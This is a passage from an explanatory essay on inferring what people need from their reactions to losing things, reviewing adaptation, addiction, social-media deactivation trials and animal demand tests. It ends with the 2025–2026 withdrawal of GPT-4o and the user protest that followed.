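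How much people appear to adapt to disability depends on the statistical method. Oswald and Powdthavee studied British people who were too disabled to work. Among the 61 they could follow for at least five years, life satisfaction averaged about 4.8 out of 7 before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later. They then used the wider survey to compare the effect of disability on people who were newly disabled with its effect on people who had also been disabled for the previous three years.

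| Method | Disability | Drop when new | Drop after three earlier years | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effects | Moderate | 0.41 | 0.20 | About 50% |
| Fixed effects | Severe | 0.60 | 0.41 | Just over 30% |
| Random effects | Moderate | 0.63 | 0.77 | None |
| Random effects | Severe | 0.96 | 1.06 | None |

A fixed-effects analysis compares each person only with themselves in other years. A random-effects analysis also compares different people, so it can understate adaptation if people with long-lasting disabilities were less satisfied to begin with. Richard Lucas used the same surveys with methods closer to random effects and found essentially no adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee could not fully explain the disagreement, but the fixed-effects figures seem more relevant to whether an individual recovers. Even these figures may combine emotional adaptation with practical recovery,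 such as learning Braille after going blind.

Annual surveys also obscure how people adapt at first, because they may reach one person a week after she loses her job and another eleven months after. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) found that dating events to within three months instead of twelve gave a clearer picture of adaptation, particularly after bad events. A more recent study, *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, followed people through their first months without work and asked about their feelings during daily life. Becoming unemployed had no immediate effect on their mood or sense of meaning, although some became less satisfied with their lives. Their well-being then stayed generally stable, with no sign of short-term adaptation. A learner that tracked only mood would have missed this loss, even though the panel studies find its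 effects to be among the most lasting.

Repeating a loss can also change the reaction. Luhmann and Eid (2009), in *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, found that life satisfaction generally fell further with repeated unemployment, but people were more satisfied at their second divorce than at their first. If a company removed the same feature several times to measure the reaction more precisely, the repeated removals could therefore strengthen or weaken that reaction.

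### Value that people stop noticing

Adaptation provides the best support for the argument for loss evidence, but also one of its hardest problems. Removing the memory reveals value that Ruth's ratings didn't reflect while she had it. Once she adapts to the loss, her ratings again fail to reflect that value, even though she no longer has the memory. In the model with c = 0, she feels neutral the day before the removal and almost exactly neutral a month after it. A developer who compared those two days would conclude that the removal had done no harm.

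Comparing different people over the same period can avoid this mistake. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study in which Yap, Anusic and Lucas found that people returned to their earlier life satisfaction after getting married, which looks like complete adaptation. But similar people who stayed unmarried became less satisfied over the same years, so those who married were better off than they would have been without marriage. This is a form of counterfactual removal, which compares having a thing with not having it in the same situation, and it didn't require taking anything away from anyone. A company could likewise compare Ruth with similar users who never had the memory, although people who choose a feature may differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't capture.

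### Patients who feel well and still want their health back

After a serious illness, people's moods can recover while they still badly want to be healthy. Researchers often measure this wish with a time trade-off, in which they ask a patient how many years of healthy life she would accept in place of a longer life with her condition. Suppose a woman on dialysis expects to live for 20 more years and would accept 14 healthy years instead, giving up six years to be well. She values life on dialysis at 14/20 = 0.7, where 1 is full health. Yet her mood may be about the same as a healthy person's, as in the dialysis study that Coleman describes.

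In a 2008 article on public policy, Loewenstein and Peter Ubel discussed this conflict between experienced utility and decision utility and concluded that neither measure is good enough by itself. If governments relied only on people's moods, kidney failure would look almost harmless and curing it would hardly seem worth the money. Relying only on people's choices would repeat their errors in predicting how they will feel.

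The gap between mood and valuation has several possible causes. Patients may care about things other than mood, such as being able to travel without planning around a machine. The question may also make them think about the illness more than they normally do. And patients may use the mood scale differently from healthy people. Oswald and Powdthavee describe someone who thinks "I guess I am a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled." They doubt that this explains their results, because long-disabled people still gave lower scores than they had before becoming disabled. That shows people don't adjust the scale completely, but they might still adjust it partly.

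Patients' own accounts of their recovery can't establish how well they have adapted. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, 44 people with spinal cord injuries rated their health on a scale from 0 to 1 in three interviews. At the first interview, they expected their ratings to rise by 0.16 by the third, but they rose by only 0.06. Their average rating hardly changed between the second and third interviews, yet at the third they remembered having improved by 0.06. Healthy people, unlike these patients, usually expect too little recovery.

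People who have recovered from a condition may also disagree with those who still have it. In 2006, Dylan Smith, Ubel, Loewenstein and others reported that people who used to have a colostomy valued life with one less than current patients did. The former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current ones may have stopped noticing what they were missing. So a learner that asks people who have lived both with and without a condition won't necessarily get a single answer.

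The amount Ruth would pay to get the memory back would still be informative after she has adapted to losing it. Suppose she feels fine a month after the loss but would pay $10 a month to have it again. Judging by her mood alone, we would put its value close to zero. Ownership isn't inflating the $10, because she no longer has the memory, and unlike most buyers she knows what she would be getting.

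### Losses with an end date

A developer can switch the memory off for a week much more easily than for ever, so the difference between reversible and permanent ostomies matters here. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed patients for six months after the operation. Surgeons could potentially reverse it for 41 of them but not for the other 30. Whether it was reversible depended mostly on anatomy, so it was unlikely to reflect the patients' personalities.

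The patients rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7 and placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best).

| | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Satisfaction, permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Ladder, reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |
| Ladder, permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |

Patients with permanent ostomies became significantly happier with their lives. Those with reversible ones seemed to become less happy, but the decline was not statistically significant. The difference in trends remained after Smith and colleagues controlled for sex, the reason for the operation and bothersome symptoms such as leaks, which were similar in the two groups.

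The study was small, and only 33 patients gave usable answers at both one week and six months. Among patients with reversible ostomies, 13 had already had the reversal by the last survey, and the researchers left out their later answers. The remaining 14 were still waiting after six months, and some may have been disappointed by the delay rather than unable to adapt. Smith and colleagues checked that patients with and without later answers had started out about equally satisfied, but this can't rule out later disappointment. Little research has followed. Whiteley, Stanaway and Randall (2026), in *Strategies for learning to live again*, write that little is known about how adaptation differs between people with temporary and permanent ostomies.

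Smith and colleagues suggest that hope hinders adaptation. People who might still escape a loss may avoid the painful work of accepting it, or may keep comparing their lives with the better ones they expect. Uncertainty may also make the loss harder to understand. This fits Wilson and Gilbert's account in *Explaining Away*, in which people attend to an event, react to it, explain it and so adapt.

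If temporary losses of software work the same way, a trial removal will exaggerate how bad a permanent one would feel. In the example, Ruth knew that the memory would return after a week, and her reaction fell by a quarter a day. If she had known that the memory was gone for good, her reaction might have fallen by 40% a day, and her rating on Thursday would have been 1.5 instead of 3. But unlike the patients, Ruth knew exactly when her loss would end, which may be easier to live with than a vague hope. Researchers would get better evidence by repeatedly asking users about a feature in the months after a company permanently withdrew it.

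### When a break restores enjoyment

If people adapt to having something, a break from it should make them enjoy it more when they have it again. Quoidbach and Dunn (2015), in *Give It Up*, tested this with chocolate. They had 55 students eat a piece in the laboratory and another a week later. In between, 16 gave up chocolate, 18 received about two pounds of it and ate as much as they comfortably could, and 21 ate as usual.

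At the second tasting, positive mood averaged 3.07 out of 5 among students who had gone without chocolate, 2.56 among those who had plenty and 2.64 among those who ate as usual. The first group also savoured the chocolate most, but neither their mood nor their savouring had risen significantly since the first tasting. The groups differed mainly because savouring and mood had fallen in the other two, though the fall in mood was less certain among students who ate as usual. The break therefore seems to have prevented adaptation during the study more than it reversed earlier adaptation.

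Nine more students dropped out after the first session, seven of them from the group that gave up chocolate. Students who badly missed chocolate may have been the most likely to leave, although the dropouts had not differed from the others at the first tasting. A trial that removed an AI feature would have the same problem, since the users who needed the feature most could quit the trial or switch to a competitor.

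Quoidbach and Dunn also describe a 2008 experiment by Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis, in which people rated a three-minute massage more highly, and would pay more to repeat it, when a 20-second break interrupted it. In *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* with or without its advertisements. The students compared it with a similar show on a scale from −5 to +5, where positive numbers meant preferring *Taxi*. Those who saw the advertisements averaged 0.92, and those who did not averaged −0.90. Another 74 students had predicted the opposite result.

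Nelson and colleagues tested whether dull advertisements simply made the show look good by comparison. They interrupted a cartoon with an advertisement that people liked about as much as the cartoon, and the interruption still increased enjoyment. Later experiments found no benefit from interruptions for people who adapt slowly or for videos that viewers don't tire of, as the theory predicts.

A much larger replication contradicts the television result. According to FORRT's *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, a team found no significant difference among 380 participants in 2019. After adding participants, bringing the total to 1,125, they found a significant difference in the opposite direction. This makes short breaks an unreliable way to restore enjoyment, though it doesn't refute the experiments with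 massage or chocolate. If Ruth were delighted to get the memory back, her delight would be some evidence of its value. But the delight would fade, and if the break had also temporarily raised her enjoyment, anyone judging by her delight would overestimate how much she enjoys the memory on an ordinary day.

### People who have learned to expect little

The most serious worry about adaptation is that people who go without something for years can stop wanting it, a phenomenon known as adaptive preferences. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. He distinguished this unnoticed change from deliberately learning to want less.

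The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Sen concluded that reported satisfaction can hide deprivation, because people with little hope of change learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Martha Nussbaum later described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them that they could demand better. Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging people's situations by what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished, as well as by how they feel.

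Like satisfaction surveys, reactions to loss can understate what matters to people who are used to having little. Nobody could have measured how much clean water was worth to these women by taking it away, because they didn't have it. People who expect poor treatment may also protest less when they lose something. Suppose an assistant has always worked badly in a minority language, and the company then drops the language. Its speakers may go back to using their second language without complaint, while many English speakers complain about a new font. A system that ranked changes by the strength of the reaction would rank the new font above the loss of the language.

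But the idea of adaptive preferences can also become an excuse for ignoring people. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to its use against disabled people who say that their lives are good and that they don't wish to be cured. To dismiss this as adaptation, critics have to assume that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. They could use the same reasoning to dismiss anyone's contentment with a life that others look down on. Barnes argues that disability by itself makes people different rather than worse off, and that much of the harm associated with it comes from how society treats disabled people.

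Barnes also distinguishes being disabled from becoming disabled. Someone who loses her hearing as an adult has to give up plans, learn new skills and perhaps leave her job, and all of this can be terrible even if life as a deaf person is no worse than life as a hearing one. Reactions to other losses also reflect both the difficulty of the change and the value of what was lost. The panel results are consistent with both Barnes's view and her critics'. Oswald and Powdthavee found that disability lowered life satisfaction for years, but everyone they classed as disabled was also unable to work, so unemployment, poverty and other people's attitudes may account for part of the effect.

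Serene Khader's 2011 book on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment keeps the concept but limits it to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that she would probably change if she thought them over under better conditions. Khader warns that many choices that look adaptive are sensible bargains. A woman who eats less than her husband may know that she deserves as much, but depend on his goodwill for something she needs more. A suspected adaptive preference is therefore a reason to talk to the person rather than overrule her.

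A company could treat a weak reaction to loss in the same way. Before dropping the minority language, it could let some speakers try a version of the assistant that works well in that language, then ask whether they would want to keep it and why. Some who had not complained for years might say yes. Others might still prefer to use the assistant in their second language, and the company would have no good reason to tell them that they had merely got used to doing so.

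## Telling need from habit when something is taken away

People who have learned to expect little may hardly react to a serious loss. Strong reactions can also mislead, because people can be very upset at losing something that does them little good. A smoker who runs out of cigarettes may think about nothing else for two days. Anyone who judged by her distress would conclude that cigarettes are among the best things in her life. An AI system trained on such reactions would learn to supply whatever people depend on, including things they are trying to give up.

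A person may react strongly to losing something because she needs it and will come to harm without it. She may instead be irritated that she can't carry out a habit, an action that a familiar situation sets off with little thought. Or she may be addicted, and want the thing intensely whether or not it is good for her. These can overlap. For example, Ruth may open the assistant out of habit and still need it to know about her son's allergy.

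### Wanting something more without liking it more

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction increases how much people want a drug without increasing how much they like it. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from something when she has it. Wanting, in their sense, is a pull towards it, often triggered by a cue such as the sight of a lighter. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence since 1993.

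Most researchers in the 1980s thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when an experimenter put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more, but they didn't appear to like it more.

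According to the theory, repeated drug use in vulnerable people makes this system overreact to drug cues. Robinson and Berridge cite a study that followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose too weak to feel and another for salt water. They insisted that both were placebos, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

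Waiting for withdrawal symptoms to pass may not be enough for a researcher to rule out the effects of addiction. The symptoms usually fade within days or weeks, but the heightened wanting can last for years, and craving can be stronger after a month without the drug than in the first few days. Craving also depends on whether the drug seems to be available. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during a long flight until it is nearly over. If Ruth were addicted to her assistant, she might be calm in the middle of a trial week and restless on its last day.

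People can act out of habit without noticing. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He usually smoked after eating and had lit up without realizing it. Robinson and Berridge doubt that habit alone can explain addiction, because people with addictions often have to be inventive to find money and a dealer. Their argument also helps in interpreting reactions to loss. If Ruth asks for "the usual Friday dinner" after the memory has gone, that is probably habit. If she spends an evening building a replacement for the memory, she is strongly motivated, though her effort alone can't show that the memory is good for her.

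The theory was meant to explain drug addiction, and even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% become addicted. Robinson and Berridge now think that something similar happens in some people who gamble or binge eat compulsively. That doesn't mean ordinary app users are addicted. Better evidence about apps comes from experiments in which people gave them up.

### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) measured both the price people put on Facebook and how they felt without it. Shortly before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States, they asked 2,743 users for the least they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer had already chosen an offer, and anyone who asked for less would receive the full offer and have to deactivate, so users could gain nothing by naming a false price. Everyone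 also had to deactivate for 24 hours regardless of their answer, so that the price would cover four weeks without Facebook and not the nuisance of deactivating. With the sample weighted to resemble American Facebook users, the median price was $100 and the mean was $180.

About 61% asked for less than $102 to deactivate Facebook. The researchers randomly offered some of them $102 to do so and offered the others nothing. More than 90% of the first group complied, according to regular checks of their profile pages. People who had asked for more than $102 took no part in this stage, so the results leave out those who most wanted to keep Facebook.

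Deactivating Facebook freed an average of an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with those who kept Facebook. Life satisfaction, for example, rose by 0.56 points from an average of 12.26 on a scale that goes up to 21. But they knew less about recent news. About 80% said deactivating had been good for them.

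During the four weeks, the researchers also texted people to ask how they felt at that moment. The answers showed neither a significant improvement nor an early slump. If anything, the estimated benefit was largest in the first week, when withdrawal from a drug would have made people feel worse.

Participants had very different experiences, which the averages don't show. One felt less stressed and didn't miss Facebook. Another, an introvert who spent a lot of time alone, felt cut off from people. Yet the trial suggests that isolated people aren't the ones who need Facebook most. On average, leaving benefited people more if they had less social contact offline and were less happy to begin with.

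A month after the trial, people who had deactivated their accounts reported using the Facebook app 12 minutes a day less than the others, or 23% less. Among iPhone users who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the reduction was only 8% and not statistically significant, so some of the reported change may be wishful thinking. Nine weeks after the trial, 5% of those who had deactivated for it were off Facebook, compared with 2.5% of the others.

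### What people learned by going without

Most participants went back to Facebook, but they might have put a lower price on it after managing without it. To find out, the researchers asked for a price at three points:

1. Before the trial, everyone priced weeks 1–4.
2. Immediately after learning whether they had to deactivate for those weeks, they priced weeks 5–8.
3. At the end of week 4, they priced weeks 5–8 again.

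Comparing the first price with the last would have been misleading. Weeks 5–8 included Thanksgiving, when some people particularly wanted to use Facebook. For those who had already deactivated, they would also have extended the absence to eight weeks. The researchers therefore compared the two prices for the same later period, and used the group that kept Facebook to measure changes that had nothing to do with deactivating. Invented averages show how the calculation works:

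| | Weeks 5–8, priced before the trial | Weeks 5–8, priced after week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated in weeks 1–4 | $100 | $95 | −$5 |
| Kept Facebook | $70 | $79 | +$9 |

The price rose by $9 among people who kept Facebook, so the other group's price should have risen by $9 too without the experience of deactivating. It fell by $5 instead, which suggests that the experience lowered it by $14. The researchers estimated a reduction of $14 to $18, depending on how they treated extreme answers, or about 14% of the earlier price.

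When people first priced weeks 5–8, those in the deactivation group already knew they were about to spend four weeks without Facebook. If they expected the break to weaken their habit, they could allow for that in their answer. The fall in price therefore measures only effects they had not foreseen. It still can't distinguish between someone who discovered that she had overrated Facebook and someone whose habit weakened more than she expected.

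People in the deactivation group heard the $102 offer just before they first priced weeks 5–8, and this seems to have raised their answers. If the offer influenced both of their prices for those weeks equally, its effect cancels out. But if its influence faded over the month, the fading explains part of the fall in price, and going without changed people's valuations by less than 14%.

Either way, people still wanted a good deal of money to repeat a month that most of them said had done them good. Allcott and colleagues don't say whether the prices or the well-being scores are the better measure of welfare. Well-being scores leave out some of what people care about, and a suggested figure can easily influence the prices people name. It's also unclear whether to use the price from before or after a break, since the break might correct a mistake or change someone's tastes.

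*Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) offers several explanations for why the price stayed so high. People may have stuck close to the figure they first gave, or failed to notice such a small improvement in their lives. They may not have wanted to be the odd one out. Or they may value news and contact with friends enough to accept a little more anxiety. If that last explanation is right, the price reflects something real that the well-being scores don't measure, and an AI system that relied on the scores would take away something people have good reason to keep.

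Sunstein found in a survey that the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use it but would want $99 to give it up. That ratio of about 20 is far larger than even those for health and safety. Sunstein suspects that some people won't pay for social media because they think it a waste of time, even though they use it. But he also thinks many people gave low answers to protest being charged for something that had always been free. A large gap between the two prices is therefore only weak evidence of habit.

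### Larger trials and smaller benefits

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger trials that took place before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate for $25 a week. They randomly chose 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and paid the rest to stay off for only the first week. The trials therefore measured the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

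Before and after their breaks, people reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The longer break improved a combined score of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram result was significant by itself (p = 0.016) but not after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested (p = 0.14). Exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit was concentrated among people over 35 for Facebook and women under 25 for Instagram.

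Phone data showed that participants who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. These trials therefore tested the effect of swapping one app for another. Someone who reaches for her phone in every queue could keep that habit throughout, so we can't infer from the small effects how she would cope without any of the apps.

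Smaller studies have had mixed results on the benefits. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and found that cutting down reduced depression symptoms by about a quarter of a standard deviation. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* reports on another review, which found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. The reviews measured different outcomes, which may explain part of the difference. The 2020 trials are stronger evidence of the effect's size, because they had more than twenty times as many participants as May's ten trials combined. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, describe a plan to test two weeks of reduced use in 23 countries,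 collecting data throughout 2026.

*Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* reports that a week of restricted use did not increase people's desire to use social networks. Together with the lack of an early slump in the 2018 trial, this suggests that most people's attachment to social media differs from drug addiction, though averages could hide a minority whose attachment is similar to it.

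### Using something while wishing nobody had it

People may also demand money to leave a platform because everyone they know is still on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about a plan for all participating students at their university to deactivate together, which the researchers promised to carry out if they recruited two thirds of the students there.

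| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment required to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment required to leave if the other participants were also being paid to leave | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to leave | $28 | $10 |

Suppose a is how well off a student is when she and her friends all use TikTok, b is how well off she is when only her friends use it, and c is how well off she is when nobody does, all in dollars. The first and last rows then give:

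a − b = 59

c − a = 28

c − b = 59 + 28 = 87

On average, then, being left out while others use TikTok is $87 worse than everyone leaving. Students without TikTok accounts, who were already in that position, would pay an average of $67 for the others to leave. For Instagram, the same calculation gives $57, and non-users would pay $39. The non-users' amounts are lower, but they had chosen to stay away and probably minded being left out less.

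Users disagreed more than these averages suggest. About 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would have been better off, by their own valuations, if the platform didn't exist. Many others were glad to have it. Some students doubted that the joint deactivation would happen, putting the chance at about 45% for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to leave. The wording of the questions can't explain the reversal, because people who were asked the same questions about map apps wanted to keep them even if everyone else was losing them too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) report the same reversal in the published version of the paper.

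This can happen even if nobody is addicted or mistaken. If a student's friends are on TikTok, it makes sense to join them, and the most common reason users gave for staying was the fear of missing out. But a system that learned from how each student reacted to losing TikTok alone would conclude that students are glad it exists, when on average they would pay to be rid of it. Anyone using loss evidence therefore has to specify who else loses the thing.

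Ruth's memory feature is probably more like a map app, since other people's use of it doesn't make her worse off. But suppose everyone else on her bookkeeping course has an assistant that remembers their coursework. Part of her reaction to losing the feature would then be a fear of falling behind, which would disappear if they all lost it together.

### When going without does harm

The students mostly feared losing each other's company. The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued in 1995 that belonging is a need and not merely something people want. One of their criteria for a need was that going without it should cause more than temporary distress. They cited higher rates of physical and mental illness among people without close relationships, although much of this evidence is correlational, and illness can also cause people to lose friends. They also expected that people with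 enough close relationships would put less effort into finding new ones, and that a new relationship could at least partly replace a lost one.

Abraham Maslow had proposed similar criteria for basic needs a few decades earlier. He counted something as a basic need if going without it makes people ill, having it prevents the illness, and getting it back cures them. People deprived of it will also choose it over other satisfactions when they are free to, and healthy people who have enough of it barely feel the desire for it. Vitamin C meets the medical criteria well. Sailors who went without it developed scurvy and recovered when they ate fresh fruit.

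Maslow's observation about healthy people supports the idea that people overlook what they always have. But scurvy shows that reactions can fail to reveal a need, because a sailor could be short of vitamin C for weeks without noticing.

The philosopher David Wiggins defined need independently of feelings. In his 1985 essay *Claims of Need*, a person needs something, in the sense that matters morally, if she can't avoid being harmed without it, given how things are and how they could realistically change. A diabetic who has never heard of insulin still needs it. Someone can also want a thing desperately without needing it. So whether someone reacts to a loss, and how strongly, doesn't settle whether she needed what she lost.

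Dependence complicates this definition. Someone who has drunk heavily for years may have a seizure if he suddenly stops, so he needs either alcohol or medical treatment to avoid serious harm. Wiggins distinguished needs by how urgent they are, how entrenched they are and whether something else could meet them. The drinker's need is urgent but not entrenched, because he can stop safely with a doctor's help and will then be better off without alcohol.

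Ruth's entrenched need is for her son's dinner to contain no nuts. The assistant's memory helps her meet that need, but so would a page of notes or a warning on the fridge. A company that asked only whether she needs the memory might miss both that the allergy information is essential and that she could supply it another way.

Deciding what counts as harm requires a view of what a good life involves, and experts could use the idea of harm to overrule people, as critics of the concept of adaptive preferences fear. Illness and injury are fairly uncontroversial harms, but it is much harder to say whether a student who never sees her friends' videos has been harmed or has only missed some fun.

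### What a mink will work for

Researchers can't ask animals what they need, so they have developed tests to find out. In a demand test, an animal has to work for something, such as by pressing a lever or pushing open a weighted door, and the experimenter gradually makes the work harder. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains that as the work gets harder, animals keep getting nearly the same amount of a necessity but soon cut back on luxuries.

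Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough combined such a test with a measure of stress in a 2001 study of farmed mink. The mink could push through weighted doors to reach extras, including a pool, a second nest and an empty cage. They worked hardest for the pool. The researchers then locked them out of some of these places for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose about as much when the mink lost the pool as when they went without food, but it didn't rise when they lost the second nest or the empty cage.

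The two measures are useful together because they have different weaknesses. Cortisol can also rise during exercise or excitement, and effort can be misleading too. In an experiment described by Robinson and Berridge, researchers stimulated a part of rats' brains involved in wanting each time the rats came near an electrified rod. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, even climbing over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks remained painful. A demand test alone would have suggested that they valued the shocks.

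But the combination can't rule out addiction. A smoker would pass both tests, because she will pay a great deal for cigarettes and be under stress without them. The mink had also got used to the pool before they lost it, so the experiment doesn't show directly that farmed mink, most of which never have a pool, suffer as much. Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, nevertheless list the lack of open water among the reasons that caged mink can't move about or forage properly. They define a behavioural need in much the same way as Wiggins, by the harm that follows when an animal can't carry out the behaviour.

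### What happens after the first reaction

Since needs, habits and addictions can all produce a strong first reaction, later observations are more informative. The research suggests roughly these patterns:

| | Need | Habit | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As time passes | Harm continues or grows unless the person finds a substitute | Slips and irritation fade | Withdrawal fades, but craving may last or grow |
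| When the thing comes back | The harm lessens | Life is slightly easier | Craving eases for a while, with no lasting benefit |
| If she can choose after a long break | She usually wants it back and can say what for | She may not bother | She may go back to it while wishing she hadn't |

Observers need to track harm as well as mood over time. People with kidney failure can return to their usual mood while still seriously ill, so a fading reaction doesn't prove that the loss only disrupted a habit.

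The apparent benefit of getting something back depends on how long the person has been without it. Suppose a smoker rates her well-being at 6 out of 10 before she quits, 3 on her second day without cigarettes and 7 after three months. If starting again returns her to 6, cigarettes appear to improve her life by 3 points if she restarts on the second day, but to make it 1 point worse if she restarts after three months. The later comparison is fairer because the earlier one credits cigarettes with relieving distress that they caused.

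A person's choice after a long break avoids some of these problems, but people may not choose what they approve of. Most Facebook users in the 2018 trial thought the break had been good for them, yet most went back. To interpret such a choice, a researcher should ask why the person made it and whether she would choose differently if everyone she knew were also giving the thing up. The surveys that priced a month without AI tools didn't remove anyone's access, so they can't show whether people's answers reflected need, habit or addiction. Attachment to a chatbot is especially hard to classify because a lonely user may talk to it out of habit and also need the company.

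Suppose Ruth's assistant loses its memory for two months. Within a few days, she stops asking for "the usual Friday dinner". She keeps pasting in her notes, but one busy evening she forgets, and the assistant suggests a pesto containing cashews. The danger to her son remains even after her habit has gone. If such suggestions stop when the memory comes back, the company has good evidence that the memory was helping to meet a need. If a permanent allergy setting would stop them just as well, the company could meet that need without storing the rest of what Ruth has told the assistant.

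## The removal of GPT-4o and what its users' protest showed

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Thousands of users objected, some in the language of bereavement, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. The protesters were reacting to a real loss rather than a hypothetical one, but their reaction is hard to interpret because several things changed at once and there was no comparison group.

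### From removal to retirement

According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that consumer accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, with no transition period. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users had it in their menus again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any further removal. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* noted that free users needed a $20 monthly subscription to get it back.

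Fortune (2025) reported that 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and that those who complained found GPT-5 colder and harsher than GPT-4o. Altman admitted to reporters that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout".

The second removal was slower. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in custom assistants until 3 April. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. More than thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters on 28 February, and by October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026),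 an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

Protesters argued that the 0.1% figure understated how many people cared about GPT-4o, because free users couldn't select it and ChatGPT kept moving everyone else to newer models unless they switched back by hand. If 5% of users pay, for example, then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had a choice. OpenAI did not say which total it had used, but 0.1% of 700 million users would be 700,000 people.

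### What the protesters wrote

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten categories it fitted. About 13% of the posts showed reliance on GPT-4o as a tool, which Lai calls instrumental dependency, and about 27% showed attachment to it as a companion. Some showed both, and 59% fitted none of the categories.

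Most of the posts in the 13% seem to come from a category called personal relevance, which covers feeling valued and understood, rather than from people who needed GPT-4o for their jobs. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were about productivity.

Wu's collection is much larger. It contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, dated August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

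| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style or quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11.4% |

Relationships rank first here too, but by a small margin. The shares are approximate because GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, classified the posts. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, using one human reader and a sample of 200 posts. The reader's agreement with a panel of AI models was moderate for most categories.

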